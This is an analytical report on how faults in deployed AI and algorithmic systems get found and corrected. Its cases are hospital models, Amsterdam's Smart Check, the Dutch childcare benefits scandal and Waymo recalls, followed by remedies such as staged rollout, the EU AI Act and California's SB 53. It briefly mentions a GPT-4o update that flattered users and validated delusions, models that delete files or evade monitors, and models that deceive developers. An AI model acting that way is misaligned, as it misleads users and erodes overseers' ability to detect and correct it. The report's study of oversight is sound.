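Many hospitals that use predictive models haven't checked them for accuracy or bias. In a 2025 Health Affairs paper, Nong and colleagues analyzed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey and found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked it for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances, and those that built their own models, were more likely to check.

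The survey relied on hospitals' descriptions of their own practice, and a hospital that tested one model once could count itself among the 61%. It also dates from before most hospitals had much experience with generative AI, which is harder to test because the same tool may do different tasks, such as summarising notes and answering drug questions. Wong and colleagues wrote in 2026 that sepsis tools were still commonly installed without a local check. All four of their health systems adjusted the second version to local data before using it, so they are probably more careful than most, and the model may do worse elsewhere.

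Developers can't easily fill the gap. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, a framework written mostly by Google employees, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) propose that developers watch for drift and instability while hospitals watch for effects on clinical work. They want monitoring to extend eventually to patients' health, but concede that data held in separate organisations may prevent it. This division of labour is sensible in principle, but it leaves hospitals to judge whether a system fits its setting, and the survey suggests that about four in ten of those using predictive models don't take the first step.

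### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam's welfare department began designing a model to select benefit applications for investigation. Caseworkers had been selecting them, and by the city's figures more than half of investigations found nothing wrong. Applicants under investigation may have to hand over bank records or receive an unannounced visit, and the process can delay money they need. The city hoped the model, called Smart Check, would flag fewer people and more of those whose applications warranted investigation. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

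The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by three news organisations. The city gave them several versions of the model, called Smart Check, and data from its live use. Smart Check scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Its developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

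They also had to choose a definition of fairness, and definitions can conflict, as in the dispute over COMPAS. Amsterdam chose to spread wrongful investigations evenly, so that innocent applicants from different groups would be equally likely to be flagged.

The first version failed that test in May 2022. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Leaving nationality and gender out of the inputs had not prevented these disparities. The city also ran the test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

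The team then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to past cases in which people of non-Western nationality had made significant errors and more to those involving people of Western nationality. The model therefore learned a weaker link between errors and traits common in the first group. Afterwards it wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at equal rates. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. In its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, Amsterdam described the bias analysis and said it would decide after a pilot whether the new method was better for its citizens.

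The pilot ran in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. A caseworker also reviewed each one, which gave the city a comparison that ordinary monitoring lacks. Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at identifying applications that needed scrutiny. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often, as the caseworkers had. The journalists found that it was also more likely to wrongly flag parents, which the city had not tested for.

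Nobody has established why the results changed. The cause may be that the team trained the model on people the city had already chosen to investigate, then used it on everyone who applied. Reweighting balances errors among the people in the old files, but it may not do so in a different population. Chance may also have contributed. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 80 people from two groups of equal size. A split of 47 to 33 or more uneven would occur about one time in seven even if the model treated both groups alike. A pilot of 1,600 people can show that a tool is performing worse than it did in tests, but it provides only weak evidence about bias in small groups.

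Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not be certain the model didn't discriminate. He and others wanted about 12 more months to refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, instead ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

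This correction loop worked quickly, before the model had replaced anyone. Lighthouse Reports, one of the three news organisations, argues that the case matters because Amsterdam had followed all the standard advice on responsible AI and still got a biased system. That's true, but the city also discovered the bias by following that advice. It had measured its caseworkers beforehand, limited the number of applicants and kept a person working on every file.

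The people whom Smart Check would have scored had objected much earlier. The Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 that includes benefit recipients, persuaded the city to drop some variables, and in March 2022 it called for the whole experiment to end. It argued that scoring everybody was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Unlike most welfare claimants, the council could speak to the people in charge, but it had no power to stop them, and the city went ahead. An official ended the experiment 20 months later for his own reasons.

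The decision also returned Amsterdam to relying on caseworkers whose choices, by the city's own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the decision "a bit like no decision". The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' bias.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amsterdam was so careful partly because of a national scandal over childcare benefit. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to pick out applications for the benefit that might be wrong or fraudulent. Over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center, the authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. It demanded repayments, often of many thousands of euros, which pushed families into debt. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up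 call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes the evictions, illness and divorces that followed.

The model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often. Amnesty International adds that the model adapted to experience without meaningful human oversight, which produced a discriminatory loop much like the one in the urn model of predictive policing.

AI was only part of the cause, and probably not the largest part. The model selected people for examination, but officials decided whom to accuse, and they applied the law so strictly that a small unpaid contribution or a missing document could cost a family a whole year's benefit. Many families came under suspicion through investigations of entire childcare agencies, which did not depend on the model's scores. Much of the harm would still have happened if a perfectly fair model had replaced this one in 2014, although the model did direct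 a harsh system at people who were less able to fight it.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2013 | The tax authority starts using the risk model |
| 2014 | The authority stops benefits for over 200 families in a single investigation |
| August 2017 | The national ombudsman publishes a report calling the treatment of 232 families disproportionately harsh |
| November 2019 | A government-appointed committee finds institutional bias in the authority's approach |
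| December 2020 | A parliamentary inquiry finds "unprecedented injustice"; the government promises each affected parent €30,000 |
| January 2021 | The cabinet resigns |

Feedback came with almost no delay. Parents knew within weeks that their payments had stopped, and they wrote letters, lodged objections and went to court. The tax authority received these complaints but treated them as the protests of suspected fraudsters. More than three years passed between the ombudsman's report and the promise of general compensation, and assessing individual claims took years more.

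The model stayed in use throughout, so the deployment cycle was long enough to find the problem, and two weeks of honest reading in 2014 could have revealed it. Families had no one who was both obliged to listen to them and able to stop the recoveries. The ombudsman could listen but only make recommendations. The courts could have stopped the recoveries, but for years the highest administrative court upheld the strict reading of the law.

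### Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is far better placed to correct its system. Its outcomes can be counted, since a car either enters a closed lane or doesn't. The company owns and operates every car and can update them all. If it doesn't act, a regulator can take its cars off the road.

Waymo's own chronology in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, shows how this works in practice. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a freeway construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. The company's safety committee began meeting the next day and restricted freeway driving until it had made the cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active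 construction. Waymo told the agency that its software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or had failed to recognise the construction zone at all.

The committee restricted freeway driving again the following day. Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June, started updating the software on 16 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. The vehicles did not have to go to a garage. The update reached the whole fleet in two weeks, whereas over a hundred of Epic's customers were still using the first version three years after the second came out.

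The fault then recurred, with eight entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese news report on Waymo's later filing. Waymo tightened its limits on 6 November, but three more cars entered a construction zone on 9 November. Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways on 11 November as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited the repeated entries and had also considered an incident in which a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. The ban stays until the company demonstrates that it has fixed the problem.

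Waymo had resumed freeway driving on 25 June, so the first recurrence it listed came at least 98 days later. The repair must have looked successful for those three months, and it may have partly worked. There were 13 entries in the spring and 11 in the autumn, but the fleet had grown by then, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that the company expanded its California service area in August. Without freeway mileage for each period, the counts don't show whether entries became rarer per mile.

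Other faults followed a similar course.

| Fault | First known event | First response | Software repair | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving past stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | Waymo decides on an update on 30 October | Complete by 17 November 2025 | More violations; new federal inquiry in November 2026 |
| Driving into floodwater | 20 April 2026 | Limits on driving the same day | Still in development when Waymo reported the recall in May | Further incidents, according to Koopman |
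| Entering freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | Restrictions after meetings from 20 April | 16 to 29 June 2026 | More entries from October |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | Tighter limits on 6 November | Interim measures by 11 November, no final repair by 20 November | California ban |
| Ignoring an officer's signal after losing sight of the officer | May 2026 | Not published | Complete on 6 November 2026 | Recall filed on 19 November |

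The school buses are the most troubling case because the company had declared the problem solved. The cars would stop for a bus and then drive on while its lights were still flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, one just after a pupil had crossed in front of the car. Waymo's chief safety officer told the local broadcaster KSAT (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025) that the November update had made the cars better than human drivers at handling school buses. A year later, Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that most of the incidents the regulator was examining had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026, which suggests that a later change may have fixed what the official remedy did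 not.

The Austin district also asked Waymo to stay off the roads for more than eight hours on school days, while children were travelling. Like Amsterdam's Participation Council, the district represented the people at risk and knew about the fault early, but it could only ask, because others had the power to stop the cars.

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the safety researcher Koopman identified a pattern by June 2026 in how Waymo handled floods, school buses and construction zones. Each time, the company made a quick fix and kept driving, more incidents followed, and a recall came only after prominent news stories. He grants that the link between news coverage and recalls may be a coincidence. He argues that such restrictions require the company to know about every road hazard in real time, and that it should have paused after the first construction-zone event. The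 autumn's events support his argument about construction zones.

Waymo's best defence is its crash record. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. If these figures are right, taking the cars off the road each time a new fault appears would send passengers back to human drivers, who injure more people.

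*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports broadly similar results from an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind reported to police than human drivers, and 81% fewer with injuries. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute warned that the federal reporting system is too weak for continuous monitoring as fleets grow. Companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo publishes its mileage.

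But the defence and the criticism are compatible. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, and its human benchmark excludes freeways, so it offers no direct evidence about the roads where California banned the cars. The 11 entries into closed lanes in the autumn caused no collisions, so they would not have appeared in crash statistics. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still repeat an error that could eventually kill a road worker. Counting the entries revealed this error within days, while crash counts would have revealed it only after somebody had been hurt.

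### Delay, authority and cost

| | Epic's first sepsis model | Smart Check | Childcare benefits | Waymo on closed freeways |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time until evidence could exist | Months, if a hospital compared alerts with diagnoses | Months of live use | Weeks | Hours or days |
| Who could stop it | Each hospital | The city | Tax authority, ministers, courts | Waymo, state and federal regulators |
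| What stopping could reverse | Future alerts, but no missed treatment | Almost everything | Money, but not evictions or broken families | Almost everything, as nobody was hurt |
| Who bore the cost of delay | Patients and ward staff | Applicants in the pilot and city taxpayers | Families, later taxpayers | Road workers and police exposed to risk; Waymo, in lost service |

Slow social effects don't explain the delays in any of these cases. Someone could have had good evidence within a year, and the long delays at Epic's customers and the Dutch tax authority came after that. The complaint that cycles are too short therefore doesn't cover many ordinary cases of misfit. Running the system for longer would not have helped the Dutch families.

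The cases provide little evidence, however, about harms that take years to develop. Nobody measured whether nurses who rely on sepsis alerts become worse at noticing sepsis themselves, or whether people in need stop applying for benefits because they expect to be treated as suspects. Even a hospital that checks its alerts every month would miss a decline in nurses' ability to notice sepsis.

The visibility of a fault seems to matter as much as speed. A video of a taxi swerving around patrol cars spread widely on social media within a week, and any viewer could see what was wrong. When a sepsis alert fails to fire, the patient just appears to be very ill, and neither the family nor, often, the doctor knows that the software could have helped. People can't complain about a fault they can't see, so in hospitals someone has to look for it.

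The consequences of delay also fell on different parties. Waymo lost its freeway trips as soon as California acted, and has a strong commercial reason to get them back. For Epic's customers, a poor model meant tired staff and missed cases, neither of which appears in a budget. The tax authority was recovering money from the people it had wronged, so its mistakes looked like success in its accounts until the government had to pay compensation. The pattern suggests that loops may work best when whoever can repair the system also suffers if it stays broken, but four cases that also differ in technology, country and law can't establish that.

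These four cases also can't show how often any of this happens, because they, like the chatbot faults described earlier, became well known when something went wrong in public or somebody opened the files. Counts of known failures don't help much either, because they come without a total to compare them with. The Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, a non-profit, lists at least 11 cases in which American states used algorithms in distributing public benefits, often with troubling results. CNN found hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. To estimate how often misfit gets corrected, researchers would have to pick systems at random from a list that agencies compile before they know the results, such as the Dutch register, and follow each one for several years whether or not anybody complained.

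## Remedies and the evidence for them

Nobody has followed a random sample of AI systems for long enough to show which remedies correct a poor fit between a system and its social setting. Most proposals are therefore supported only by an argument, a single case, or experience from another field such as medicine. In the table, "evidence about outcomes" means evidence that people fared better or that somebody changed a faulty system sooner.

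| Remedy | What it changes in the loop | Evidence about outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opt-in tests and staged rollout | Fewer people meet a fault before detection | A few cases, including Amsterdam's pilot |
| Evaluation built around the setting | Testers look for the signals that matter there | Invented examples only |
| Public harm registries | Signals from many products reach one place | Some from road safety |
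| "Minimum viable evidence" | Trial repairs start before diagnosis is complete | Rationale only |
| Researchers' access to usage data | Outsiders can help with detection and diagnosis | New findings, but no known correction |
| Longer retirement notice | Deployers get time to recheck fit | Earlier migrations, but nothing about fit |
| Continued access to old versions | Longer time in service | One mixed case, GPT-4o |
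| Waiting periods between models | Models succeed one another more slowly | Rationale only |
| Legal duties to monitor and report | Providers must collect signals and pass them on | Good for drugs, too early for AI |
| Changes agreed with a regulator in advance | Quicker release of repairs | Rationale only |

### Starting with fewer people

After the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to release some updates first in an opt-in phase, where volunteers know that the version is unfinished and report problems. In a staged rollout, the provider gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users without asking for volunteers, watches for trouble and then raises the share in steps.

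Releasing an update to a few users first limits the damage from a fault but doesn't make anyone better at recognising it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and OpenAI took about three days from the start of the release to conclude that the model was misbehaving. If it had held the update at 1% of users for those three days, at most about five million people would have used the flattering version, and they could still have produced plenty of complaints. But OpenAI had already tried the update on some users in its A/B test, and they liked it. Testing on volunteers can also mislead, because people who sign up for unfinished software tend to be keen and skilled, and may do well with a program that baffles beginners.

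For slow harms, each stage has to last as long as the harm takes to appear. Suppose 60 schools want the tutoring program, and a lottery picks 20 to start in September, 20 in January and 20 the following September. Summer exam results can then be compared between pupils who have had ten months of the program, five months and none. The trial at 19 universities similarly used comparison classes that started a term later. The last 20 schools lose a year's benefit if the program works, though a provider that can't train staff at 60 schools at once would have to make some of them wait anyway. The provider would also have to keep the same model for the whole year.

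Amsterdam's pilot is the best argument for starting small. The city found that its Smart Check model did no better than caseworkers, and it found this before the model had replaced any of them.

### Testing for what the setting needs

A small trial still needs something to measure. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) proposes a six-stage method that begins with the people around a system and works back to the tests. Its running example is a chatbot for schools.

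1. Teachers, school leaders and families explain what they hope for and fear. One fear is over-reliance, meaning that teachers and pupils leave their own judgements to the chatbot.
2. Evaluators decide what would count as evidence of it and plan how to collect that evidence.
3. They run trials in real classrooms, with teachers of different seniority and experience, and they include people who don't use AI.
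4. They turn the fear into a number, such as how often a teacher checks an AI-written quiz against what pupils are supposed to learn.
5. They explain the results to the school in plain language and discuss what to do.
6. The school and district keep watching for changes, which may send everyone back to the first stage.

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) illustrates the first stage with an imagined rail company that wants software to rank applicants for control-room jobs. Staff ask whether the tool saves time or creates rework, and whether it shifts liability onto frontline workers. The evaluators also record how the tool might influence decisions. For example, a recruiter under time pressure may simply choose the applicants at the top of the list, and a test of the scores' accuracy would miss that.

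The written brief describes the setting (C), so most of it should carry over when the provider changes the model (M), an advantage that neither paper stresses. A school could reuse its definition of over-reliance for years, though it would have to repeat the measurements for each new model.

Neither paper reports a deployment that went better because of the method. Schwartz and colleagues concede that it is slower and more expensive than automated testing, and that many teams may be unable to do it alone. They suggest shared methods and libraries of ready-made measures. Sharing would help, but about four in ten American hospitals with predictive models hadn't checked the models' accuracy locally. An organisation that skips that check is unlikely to take on a six-stage method unless someone else pays or a law requires it.

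### Getting evidence sooner

In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, Orben and Matias (2025) argue that research is slow because of a self-reinforcing cycle. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, technology companies invest too little in safety research, so the work falls to independent scientists, who lack the money and data to produce strong causal evidence in time. Without that evidence, governments struggle to regulate, and companies have even less reason to pay for the research. Matias adds that some executives have allegedly refused to commit substantial resources to safety until they see causal evidence that they also decline to fund.

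On this account, longer deployment cycles alone wouldn't solve the problem, because researchers without data would still learn little. The account fits social media best, and most of its evidence comes from there. Some AI providers have since published unflattering figures about their own products.

One of Orben and Matias's remedies is a public registry of harms. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, describes a version in *Bad If True* that would rank possible harms by how serious they would be if real. New evidence would move an entry up, down or off the list. Consumer Reports argues that such a list is especially useful for products that behave differently for each user, because surveys and laboratory tests tend to miss harms to small groups. If a chatbot harms one user in 2,000, a survey of 1,000 users has only a 39% chance of including anyone it harmed.

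Like the incident databases, a registry can't show how common a harm is, and organised groups can flood it with reports. After OpenAI removed GPT-4o, tens of thousands of protest posts appeared under one hashtag, and a registry that simply counted reports might have ranked the removal above the model's flattery. Consumer Reports answers that the list would only alert people to problems worth studying. There is some support for this from road safety, where the Austin school district's count of Waymo cars passing stopped buses helped expose a fault that average crash rates had not shown. But a car passing a school bus is much easier to identify than a chatbot making someone lonelier.

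Orben and Matias also propose "minimum viable evidence", a lower standard of proof for starting to test a remedy. They argue that researchers and designers now often have to prove that a product causes harm before they can test a remedy, and they would do both at the same time. Panels of experts or affected people would set the standard, which would drop if a company obstructed research and kept its safety tests secret.

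Trying a fix for a suspected harm is worthwhile when pB > c, or p > c/B, where p is the probability that the harm is real, B is the benefit of the fix if it is, and c is the downside of trying it. As an invented example, suppose B is 100. If testing a reminder to take a break has a downside of 5, any probability above 5% justifies the test. If removing the chatbot from schools has a downside of 60, officials should want a probability above 60%. Fixes that are easy to make and reverse can therefore start on much weaker evidence than bans.

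The main worry is that weak evidence leads to bad policy. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Translating Scientific Evidence into Effective Policies for Health and Technology* summarises a 2026 chapter by Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, who warn that without better data policymakers may act on incomplete or misleading information, and that overly restrictive rules could deprive people of the benefits of digital products. They also accept that waiting can let harm continue. The disagreement narrows if the lower threshold of evidence applies only to trials with comparison groups, but it becomes serious if a temporary measure stays in place because nobody returns to check it.

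Researchers also want access to what companies already know. *Independently testing prosocial interventions*, a set of recommendations from 31 researchers, cites an analysis of 20 years of online safety research in which only 2% of the studies were experiments on live platforms. Companies run such experiments constantly but publish only selected results. Outsiders can study platforms without the companies' permission by using browser extensions that change or record what consenting users see.

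Access to logs also has limits. Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers, described earlier, produced findings about how people use Claude but no known correction. To learn whether a tutoring program teaches anything, researchers would have to link pupils' conversations to their exam marks, which the provider doesn't have.

### Keeping old versions available

Deployers in Kim's study tended to migrate earlier when they had longer notice, but migrating early doesn't show that the new model suits the setting. To find that out, a school needs time to compare the old and new models. If notice arrives in October and the school wants to compare them over a full school year, it has to wait 11 months for the next September and then ten more for the results. It would need 21 months' notice, which is longer than GPT-5's entire time in the API.

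A provider could avoid the problem by committing to support some versions for years, as makers of other software already do. Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu operating system, issues a long-term version every two years and supplies it with security fixes for at least five years. Hospitals and schools could choose a long-term model while consumers moved on to newer ones.

Keeping an old model available also preserves its faults. When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, people who depended on it were relieved, but a model that could validate delusions remained in use for six more months. Serving an old model to few customers ties up expensive hardware.

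Providing access only for research would be cheaper. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Researchers can therefore repeat an old experiment if Anthropic agrees to run the model. The promise does not keep a model available to a school that is in the middle of a trial.

More time to correct an AI system doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct it. Many hospitals kept using Epic's first sepsis model long after outside researchers had reported its failings.

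### Waiting between models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines a law for developers of the most capable models. It would include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside companies, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

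A waiting period after each new model is meant to keep recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better successor that then does the same faster, from moving too fast for people to supervise. Suppose the first new model takes 120 days to build and each one after it takes half as long as the one before. The sixth would be ready after about 236 days. A 14-day wait after each model would delay the sixth to day 306, a 60-day wait to day 536, and a 90-day wait to day 686. The real effect would be smaller, because a company could keep using its previous model for the same research during the wait.

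The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations might be enough to reach a dangerous level. On the invented timetable above, Anthropic's wait would delay the sixth model by only ten weeks. Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker* that outsiders can't check whether a company is waiting at all, and that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as exempt safety research. Amodei's best answer to this is embedded evaluators, but Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies haven't given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

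This 90-day wait was not meant to reveal misfit and would do so poorly, even if the public could use the model throughout. It would be long enough to notice flattery, repeat the eight-week trial in Sierra Leone or just cover a twelve-week school term, but far too short for exam results that take ten months. It would also miss most evidence about delusions and dependence, since the median length of chatbot use in the reported cases was a year. An office that needs 18 months to rewrite its procedures would have barely started.

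The public may not have access to the model during the wait. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic recently paused general release of new frontier models. Keeping a model internal protects the public from most direct harm, but it also removes the public's feedback. A company's own engineers may find that a model deletes files or evades its monitors, but they won't discover that it takes too long for a forty-minute lesson. If the company skips two versions and releases the third, schools and hospitals also have to adapt to a larger change at once, with less experience of similar models. OpenAI originally argued for iterative deployment on the grounds that gradual release avoids this. Losing the feedback is plainly worth it for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but probably not for an ordinary tutoring program.

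### The European duty to monitor

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the broadest attempt to make correction a legal duty. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including software for hiring people, deciding on welfare benefits and assessing pupils. These rules would probably cover a tutoring program that measures what pupils have learned and uses the result to steer their lessons, but not a general chatbot that pupils consult at home.

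The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the current text of the monitoring rule, requires providers to actively collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers. They must use this data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The requirements overlap with fit, but a system could meet them all and still fit its setting poorly, for example by taking up a quarter of every lesson.

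The duty has been delayed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, moved the start of the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring, welfare and education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. That 16-month delay is as long as GPT-5's entire period of availability in OpenAI's API. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the rules now start on 2 August 2028. Legislators blamed late technical standards and unprepared national authorities for the delays.

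The amendments postponed the rules that define high-risk systems but did not change the date of Article 72, so for now the monitoring duty has almost nothing to apply to. Sources therefore disagree about whether it already applies. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists it as in force since 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, dates the related duty to report serious incidents from December 2027.

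The amendments also loosened the duty. The European Commission was to issue a binding template for monitoring plans. Under the new wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* shows beside the old, the Commission will instead issue guidance by 2 September 2027. The Council of the European Union says the purpose is to give companies more flexibility. A hiring tool and a medical scanner do need different plans, but if every provider of tutoring software measures something different, a regulator will struggle to spot a fault that their products share.

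An exemption for older systems could discourage repairs. European Parliament and Council rules exempt a system that was on the market before the start date, unless its design changes significantly. A provider that knows its old hiring tool is unfair may therefore face all the duties if it redesigns the tool and none if it does nothing. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so the exemption will end for welfare offices but not for private employers.

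Providers will have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a repeat of the Dutch childcare scandal should qualify, though the tax authority might not have recognised its own conduct as an incident.

### Agreeing changes in advance

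Regulation can slow repairs as well as prompt them. In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has let the maker agree on a predetermined change control plan with the agency, and changes that follow the plan need no further application. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan should describe the intended changes, set out how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

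Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan allows it to retrain the software every three months on new images. Each version must detect at least 92% of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images, and its score must not fall by more than three percentage points for any group of patients or type of scanner. One new version detects 94% overall, up from 93%, but its score on images from portable bedside machines drops from 90% to 84%. The company can't release this version under the plan. Adding pneumonia detection would require a new application, because the plan doesn't cover it.

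The plan saves time at release and makes the company commit to a standard before it sees the results. There is little public evidence on whether patients do better as a result. The tests also usually measure accuracy, and Epic's sepsis model showed that an accurate enough tool can still overwhelm a ward with alerts. A company could add a limit on alerts per nurse per shift to its plan, which would bring it closer to testing whether the tool fits the ward.

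The approach suits narrow tools best, because nobody can list in advance what a general chatbot might do after retraining. More frequent releases also mean that each version is in use for less time, so a plan that helps with faults that appear quickly can make slower-developing ones harder to study.

### California's incident reports

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

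The definition is narrow. It covers injuries or deaths that result from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage, and models that deceive their developers in ways that increase such a risk. It would not cover the flattering GPT-4o update or a tutoring program that taught pupils nothing, and it probably would not cover the mental health crises that followed long conversations with ChatGPT.

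Incident reports could help legislators write more targeted rules later, but these reports will concern catastrophes. Zvi doubts that required documents reveal how a company behaves, because Anthropic already had a safety framework and wrote a separate one to satisfy SB 53. The state will start publishing anonymised summaries of the incidents in 2027, so nobody can yet judge whether the reports lead to corrections.

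### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is trying a more gradual kind of oversight. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot that began on 5 October and lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical products. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

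By the 3/p rule, 100 patients give a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects about 3% of patients, and 500 patients give the same chance of seeing one that affects 0.6%. The table lists the chances for other rates.

| Share of prescriptions with a fault | Chance of at least one in the first 100 | Chance of at least one in the first 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost certain |
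| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

These figures assume that the physician recognises every fault. If the physician recognises only half, the pilot needs twice as many patients to have the same chance of detecting a fault. The weekly sample adds evidence slowly. With 50 prescriptions a week, the state would wait 60 weeks for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one prescription in 1,000.

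This is probably enough for acne creams. The most common harm is irritated skin, and a physician can use the patient's answers to spot the more serious mistakes, such as a treatment unsuitable in pregnancy. The same thresholds would be far too low for blood thinners, where an error in one prescription in 1,000 could kill people.

The thresholds count patients but ignore time. Acne treatments usually take two or three months to work, so if 500 people sign up in the first fortnight, oversight drops to its lowest level before anyone knows whether the treatments helped. A physician reviewing the paperwork can judge whether a prescription was sensible, but only a follow-up appointment or survey shows what happened to the patient's skin. A minimum period at each stage would be a simple way to stop oversight from dropping too early. The count should also restart when the company replaces the underlying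 model, since 500 good prescriptions from one model are weaker evidence of how the next will perform.

### What drug monitoring can teach

Medicine has the strongest evidence that monitoring after release finds harms that earlier tests missed. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*, Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new treatments. Safety problems later led to a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most serious kind) or a safety notice from the agency for 71 of them (32%). The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years, which is longer than any model in the earlier table lasted (the longest was GPT-4, at 40 months).

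The painkiller Vioxx shows why that time matters. Merck sold it from 1999 until September 2004, when a trial of about 2,600 patients found that it roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The original analysis found the difference only after 18 months of use, though later analyses disputed that timing. Half of the patients received a placebo. The other half took the same molecule as the millions who used Vioxx outside the trial, so five years of evidence all concerned one product. If Merck had changed the molecule every four months, a three-year trial would have covered nine different drugs and might not have shown that any of them was harmful.

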